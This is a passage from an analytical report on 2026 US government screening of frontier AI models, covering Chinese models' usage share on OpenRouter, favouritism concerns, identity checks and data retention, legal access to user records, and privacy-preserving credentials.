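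Most of the available usage data comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* relayed figures from CNBC. Fortune (2026) published later figures in August, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* has the most recent ones.

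| Period | Chinese models' share of tokens | Whose use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | American companies | Park |
| Every week from 8 February 2026 | At least 30% | American companies | Park |
| Weekly peak reported by 7 July | 46% | American companies | Park |
| Mid-July | 58% | American companies | Fortune |
| August | More than 60% | All users | Fortune |
| Week to 22 November | 53% | All users | Yicai Global |

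Most of the rise came before the June order. The November week was the 30th in a row that Chinese models led the platform, so the run began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order. Gordon reported that the four most-used models were already Chinese in the week that Anthropic shut down Fable 5.

The jump among American companies from 46% to 58% came after the shutdown, but a loss of confidence in American developers and a price war could explain it equally well. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50. Free offers can also change the figures quickly. OpenRouter's total volume rose by about 150% in one week after Tencent and the American company Nvidia each offered a model for free, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*.

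OpenRouter isn't a good sample of the whole market either. Sinolytics says OpenRouter's users tend to be independent developers and start-ups that watch their costs. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents were sending 79% of the platform's tokens by November. Agents reread their own work dozens or even hundreds of times, so one automated project can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

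Token share is also a poor measure of revenue share. If every Chinese model charged DeepSeek's price and every other model charged Fable 5's, Chinese developers would have 53% of the tokens but only about 7% of the revenue. Real prices vary far more than this example assumes, but spending data do show a much smaller shift toward Chinese models than token data do.

Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, looked at its customers who pay for AI. The share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models, including Chinese ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated.

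The evidence that the shutdown itself changed anyone's mind is anecdotal. Developers and executives told The Information that they had been "burned" by building on Fable 5 and then losing it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was trying Chinese models, according to the same article, but its chief executive said this was to hold down costs. Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the shutdown, though the company had also just released GLM-5.2. Demand for Chinese models clearly grew in 2026, mostly because they were cheap, but the claim that US screening added to it is still mainly a prediction.

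There is even less evidence of a move to national models. Harriet Rees, an adviser appointed by the British finance ministry, called the banks' lack of access to Mythos a reason to build domestic AI and to form ties with companies in China and France. Austria's digital minister suggested inviting Anthropic to establish itself in the EU. RUSI describes a British industry group that includes the defence company BAE Systems and plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

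These are plans, and some governments had started before June. South Korea, for example, had launched a state-backed contest to build Korean-language models, and Chile's president had announced a Latin American model in February. Contracts or budgets that moved away from American developers because of the order would be much stronger evidence, but none are publicly known.

Some allies reacted by staying close to the United States. Axios reported that in late June, while the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another. An executive at the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and to "build around what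 we can't".

### The charge of favouritism

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was choosing GPT-5.6's users "company by company". In a statement that O'Brien quoted, she described the process as "Just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out." Trahan is also a sponsor of an alternative, the Frontier Act, which would give oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led body.

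The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned that under secret rules the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one developer's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president or his family had invested. The think tank presented both cases as hypothetical. It also accepted that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way, and wanted limits on "any president".

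The administration's feud with Anthropic makes the worry easier to understand. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". But officials also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI was on much better terms with them, and they let Anthropic's Fable 5 return first. These decisions don't look like a simple plan to punish Anthropic and reward its main rival, though they don't show how officials chose among customers.

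The short length of the GPT-5.6 preview is a strong defense of the process, since few companies gain a decisive advantage in 13 days. The defense is weaker for Mythos, because some allied banks waited about three months for it. The executive order also doesn't cap the length of a preview, so a future one could run through the last months of an election campaign.

Some users also have a good claim to early access. An attack on a power company or a bank can hurt millions of people who never chose an AI model, so it makes sense to let those who defend such systems find flaws in them early. OpenAI applied this principle in May, when it opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure without any known government request. But by this principle, a British bank has as strong a claim as an American one, and both have a stronger claim than a political party. Without the customer list,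 nobody outside can check whether officials followed the principle for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could publish the list now that the preview is over, because attackers could no longer use it to learn who has the model.

Developers were already choosing early customers without public rules, and critics find this reply the hardest to dismiss. Pietro Schirano, who runs the start-up MagicPath AI, said in July that he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). Theo Browne, the chief executive of T3 Chat, described having access to the model and then losing it. OpenAI alone had decided to give both men a lead over their competitors, who probably had no chance to apply.

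Competition limits a developer's favouritism but not the government's. OpenAI wants customers, so it has a reason to let most of them in eventually, and a company it turns down can try Anthropic or Google. If officials screen the first users of all three, a company they reject can't get the newest closed models from anyone. It may also hesitate to complain, because the same government awards contracts, investigates companies and decides who gets the next model.

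## What do users have to reveal, and who sees it?

For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI gave the US government the names of about 20 customers. Anthropic asks some users for a passport and a live selfie, but it does so for its own reasons. There is no public evidence that the government asked for those checks or has received the documents.

### Who holds which records

Screening can produce four kinds of record: lists of customer organisations, identity documents with face scans, statements of purpose, and logs of conversations with the model. The logs are often the most revealing, because a security team's requests may reveal its employer's source code and unfixed flaws.

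| Who | Organisations' names | Passports and face scans | Statements of purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Anthropic can view them on a contractor's system | Yes | Yes, usually for a limited time |
| Identity-checking contractor | Those it checks | Yes | Not known | No known access |
| Cloud reseller | Its own customers | No known role in the developer's check | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |
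| US government | Yes, for GPT-5.6 and Mythos | None known | Probably some | Only through legal demands, as far as the public knows |

Officials may have received more than names. They help review applications for Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access, which would be difficult without some information about each applicant's work. Anthropic's reports of malicious activity may also identify accounts. Neither company has published what it sends to officials.

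Even a list containing only the names of approved users is sensitive. A thief could use it to choose whose logins to steal, and it could identify individuals, since a one-person consultancy may trade under its owner's name. Parties other than the developer and the government also have to know who is approved. The GPT-5.6 preview was also available through Bedrock, so Amazon presumably had to know which of its customers had approval.

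### Anthropic's passport checks

Anthropic began asking for ID in April 2026, in what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. On 8 June, Anthropic published a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, with a section on "Verification Data". The policy applies only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business accounts and the developer platform have separate terms.

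ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, reproduces the new section. Depending on the method, Anthropic may collect:

- an image of an identity document and the details on it, such as the ID number and date of birth;
- a photo or video of the user;
- a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to match a face to the photo on the document;
- the result of the check.

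Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the identity checks were for a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. These users could prove their identity to appeal instead of losing access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Shihipar said the policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

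The dates support him on the second point. Anthropic published the policy four days before the 12 June order and had been checking some users' IDs since April. The Next Web found the timing hard to separate from the company's wider conflict with the US government, but reported no government request.

The appeals explanation is less complete, because Anthropic says on its help page that users may also have to verify themselves when "accessing certain capabilities" or during "routine platform integrity checks". The Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* points out the same gap. Applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme also have to show photo ID, even though they aren't appealing against a decision. Shihipar may have described the most common case accurately, but Anthropic has not published what causes it to flag accounts, so users can't tell how likely they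 are to face a check.

Persona, a San Francisco company, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems. As the "data controller", Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps them. If a user seems to be under 18, Anthropic offers a separate age check through another contractor, Yoti, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

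Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who someone is, but its contractors may also use the data for the related purpose of fraud prevention. In a version of the help page that covers only individuals, Anthropic wrote that Persona must delete the data within limits Anthropic has set. The version that also covers businesses omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural.

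Anthropic has published retention periods for most other records in *How long do you store my data?* and, for businesses, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Consumer chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days more |
| Consumer chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Consumer chat the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
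| API requests and answers | 30 days, with exceptions |
| ID images and selfies | No published period |

Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the documents, the Miami Herald reported. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images "immediately" after processing.

Developers may also store users' requests for longer when a model is more powerful. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their requests, but Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable 5 so that it could detect and study jailbreaks. It admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers".

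### What US agencies can obtain

The main American law on stored communications dates from 1986, and courts have not fully settled how it applies to chatbots. In practice, the large developers treat users' conversations much as email companies treat messages. An agency has to make a stronger legal case to get more revealing records.

| Legal tool | Does a judge approve it first? | What an agency can get |
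|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually not | Basic account details, such as name, email address and payment method |
| Court order for records | Yes | Other account records, but not conversations |
| Search warrant | Yes, on probable cause | Conversations |
| National security letter | No | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance law | A special court supervises, but does not approve every target | Account details and conversations |
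| Preservation request | No | Nothing yet; the company keeps a copy while the agency seeks legal authority |

In an emergency that threatens someone's life, a company may also hand over data without any of these.

Such demands are growing quickly from a low base. Anthropic received none in the first half of 2025, excluding national security demands, which it reports separately and only in broad ranges. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 demands for account details and provided data in 7 cases. It also received 2 demands for content, covering 8 accounts, and complied with both. OpenAI received 224 demands for account details and 75 for content in the same six months. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 for account details and 146 for content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

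The published figures don't show how many of these cases involved a passport image. A subpoena to Persona might not appear in Anthropic's count, since Persona holds the images. The reports count subpoenas, warrants and similar demands, so they probably also leave out the GPT-5.6 customer list, which OpenAI handed over at the government's request.

### When a company hands data over voluntarily

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies. If a developer finds evidence of a crime in its own logs and reports it, police can generally read what the developer gives them without a warrant. If officials told the developer to search, a court may treat the developer as the government's agent and require a warrant. When officials make a vague request over the phone, it can be unclear which rule applies, and the user may never learn of the request.

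The 1986 law bars the providers it covers from volunteering customer records to the government, even basic ones, unless an exception applies. The customer's consent is one exception, and a company eager to join a preview would probably give it. Others cover emergencies and the provider's need to protect its own service.

Anthropic's written policy is stricter. The company pledges not to disclose customer information in response to government requests without valid legal process, except in an emergency, and normally to notify the user. Yet in the spring it gave officials a list of 111 organisations with access to Mythos, and no subpoena for that list is publicly known. The company may have offered the list unprompted, or the organisations may have agreed to its disclosure. Either would be consistent with the policy, but the case shows that a pledge about government requests gives users little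 protection when a developer wants the government's goodwill.

The new privacy policy narrows one ground for disclosure, although some angry users assumed it was simply looser than the old one. The January version, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, allowed Anthropic to disclose personal data to authorities "in response to their requests". The July version refers instead to an "enforceable governmental request". But it also allows disclosure on a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address illegal activity or enforce Anthropic's terms, and a developer worried about a hacker could rely on any of these grounds.

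Once an agency has the data, the developer's deletion schedule no longer protects the user. The Privacy Act of 1974 gives citizens and permanent residents some rights over federal records about them, but it doesn't protect companies or most foreigners. An export licence would give officials another way to get user data, because export rules require companies to keep records of licensed transactions for five years and produce them when officials ask.

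### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about living people, which includes passport scans but mostly excludes lists of company names. A developer needs a legal basis for collecting a passport scan, may collect only the data its purpose requires, and may keep it only as long as necessary. It must also tell people how long it will keep their data, or at least how it decides. Anthropic refers users to general criteria in its privacy policy, and a regulator might want something more specific for passports.

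A facial template used to identify somebody gets extra legal protection. The usual legal basis for processing one is the person's explicit consent, and Anthropic names consent as a basis for biometric checks. But consent must be freely given, and a user who must either scan their face or lose an account they need for work could argue that they had no real choice. Offering a human review that doesn't use a facial template would largely answer that objection.

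The GDPR also restricts transfers of data to foreign authorities. An American court can order an American company to produce data wherever the company stores it, but the GDPR doesn't recognise a foreign order by itself as grounds for a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. An American developer ordered to hand over data about a user in France could therefore have to break one law to comply with the other. It can avoid part of this problem by not keeping a copy of the user's passport.

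Some American states have strong rules of their own. The Next Web noted that Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting facial geometry without proper consent, and that Facebook settled a class action under that law for $650 million.

### Identification for everyone in China

China applies real-name rules to ordinary users, not just those who want a powerful model. Under its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, publishing and messaging services must obtain users' real identities and refuse anyone who won't provide them. In January 2023, China extended this requirement to "deep synthesis" services, which include those that generate text, images and speech with AI. Providers must verify users by means such as a phone number, a national ID number or a company's registration code, and may not let unverified users publish.

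Phone companies already register each number to a person, so most users can pass the check in seconds by typing in a code sent by text message. The AI company may never see an identity card, but the authorities can use the phone number to work out who owns the account.

Since July 2025 China has also offered a voluntary national "network number" that people can give to websites in place of their name and ID number. Companies then hold less personal data, so hackers can steal less from them. The state system that issues the number can still link it to its holder, so the scheme protects people's privacy from companies much better than from the government.

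These rules make users traceable but don't require anyone to check whether they are trustworthy. A Chinese hacker with a registered phone passes as easily as a hospital's security team. American screening has so far covered far fewer people, who have had to answer much harder questions.

### Leaks and deterred users

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer-support system run through a contractor and may have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many of these users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. Anthropic says it carries out many of its own checks for the same reason. Appeals are a weak point because a person may need to look at the document again, which gives the company a reason not to delete it immediately.

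The evidence against Persona is much weaker. The Next Web reported that roughly 2,500 Persona files had been accessible on a US government-authorised endpoint, but it was unclear how sensitive they were. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected to the company's link with the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund has backed both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel has no role in its operations or decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Objections to an investor may lead some people to refuse the check, but they aren't evidence of a leak.

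From 2007, South Korea required major websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down a year later, finding that it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

Some evidence also suggests that people avoid lawful activity when they feel identifiable. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, and found that views fell abruptly, by about 20%, after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. This situation differs from screening because the readers were reacting to news about surveillance and Wikipedia did not ask them for identity documents.

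*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) examined a case closer to ID checks, using Google search data from American states that had passed age-check laws for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a leading site that did not comply rose by 48%. The data can't separate adults who disliked the check from minors it was meant to stop, and the complying site blocked visitors from some states altogether. Still, many people evidently looked for a site that didn't check ages. AI users who want to avoid screening can similarly download an open-weight model.

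ID checks probably deter some users more than others, depending on the kind of access they want. A professional tester already signs contracts under their own name and has little to lose by giving that name to a developer. Someone asking a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner has more reason to stay anonymous, and gains nothing from exploit-writing tools. This is another reason to require ID only for the dangerous functions.

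### Checking without keeping the documents

The simplest remedy is for the developer to check the document, record the result and delete the image. It then holds an entry such as "identity confirmed, 3 December", which is of little use to a thief. The developer can no longer re-examine a disputed document, but it could ask the user to show it again.

Preventing one person from opening many accounts is harder, because the developer has to recognise a passport it has seen before. It could store a scrambled version of each passport number. With ordinary scrambling, though, a thief could scramble every possible number and look for matches, so the developer would need to use a secret key and store it separately from the list.

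A certifier could also check a security firm once and vouch for it to every developer. That would help the ten-person firm in Ohio, which now has to send similar paperwork to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fewer companies would hold copies of the documents, but the certifier would become a more valuable target for hackers and subpoenas. If developers contacted the certifier at every login, it would learn which models each firm used and when. A firm could avoid that by presenting a signed certificate that developers can verify without contacting the certifier.

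### Proving one fact without giving a name

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that go further, proving a fact about a person without identifying them. With such a credential, one of the Ohio testers could show a developer that she holds a current security certification without revealing who she is.

1. The certifying body checks her passport and exam record. Her phone creates a secret number, which it never reveals.
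2. The body signs a digital credential containing her name, her certification, its expiry date and a sealed form of the secret. It publishes a key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
3. When she applies, the developer sends her phone a random challenge and asks for proof of a current certification.
4. Her phone calculates a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that she holds a validly signed credential, that the certification is current and that she knows the secret inside. It does not reveal her name, the secret or the signature itself.
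5. The developer checks the proof against the published key and lets her in. Her phone makes a fresh proof each time, so the developer and the certifying body can't match her visits by comparing records.

Around 1990, Claus Schnorr published a method for proving that you know a number without revealing it. Small numbers are enough to show how it works. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23.

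The tester's secret is 7. Her phone has published 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. To prove that it has the 7, the phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The developer replies with a random challenge, say 4. The phone answers with 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which it can shorten to 9 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The developer then checks that 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 6, so the proof holds.

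The answer 9 doesn't reveal the 7, because the random 3 hides it. An impostor could succeed only by guessing the challenge beforehand. With numbers this small, a guess would be right one time in 11, so real systems use numbers dozens of digits long. They also hide the published value, 13 in this example, because a fixed value would identify her just as her name would.

Anthropic's consumer checks can't use zero-knowledge proofs today because the company accepts only physical documents, not digital IDs. Google released code for such proofs in 2025, and EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, although the wallets don't have to use zero-knowledge proofs.

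### Anonymity against tracing

Preventing the developer from connecting one visit with the next protects testers, but it also means the developer can't ban someone who has misused the model. That person can return with the same credential and look like someone new.

One solution is for the phone to combine its secret with the developer's name to produce a fixed pseudonym. OpenAI would see the same pseudonym each time and could ban it, while Anthropic would see a different one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed credentials of this kind in *Personhood credentials* (2024), mainly so that people could prove online that they are human. However, OpenAI could then follow all of a person's activity on its services, though without learning their name. Anthropic couldn't recognise somebody OpenAI had banned, so developers would be unable to share warnings about dangerous users the way banks do.

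Police investigating an attack on a hospital will want the real name behind a pseudonym. The system could require each user to attach their encrypted name, along with a proof that the name matches the credential. A separate body would hold the decryption key and use it only under a court order. Users would have to trust that body to resist hackers and informal pressure from officials, much as they now have to trust Persona.

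Withdrawing a credential is also hard. If the certifying body decertifies the tester, developers need to stop accepting her credential, but they don't know which one is hers. They can require each tester's phone to prove that its credential isn't on a list of cancelled ones, but every phone then has to keep up with changes to the list. Alternatively, the body can issue credentials that expire after a day. A decertified tester would then keep access for at most a day, which is long enough to do serious damage with a model that writes exploits, though the developer's monitoring might catch her first.

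A credential also can't make the conversations anonymous, because the developer still sees the user's internet address, whatever the user types, and often a payment card. A tester who uploads a hospital's network plan has identified the hospital, and perhaps herself. For the highest tiers of cyber access, developers ask for client contracts and the names of the systems under test, so hiding the applicant's name would achieve little.

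Anonymous credentials suit simpler questions, such as whether a user is an adult or already has an account. They could also have helped with the order of 12 June. A passport office could issue a credential proving that someone is an American citizen, which would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 open to citizens without collecting passports. Green-card holders would have needed a separate credential, and users would have needed their credentials on their phones before 5:21 that afternoon.
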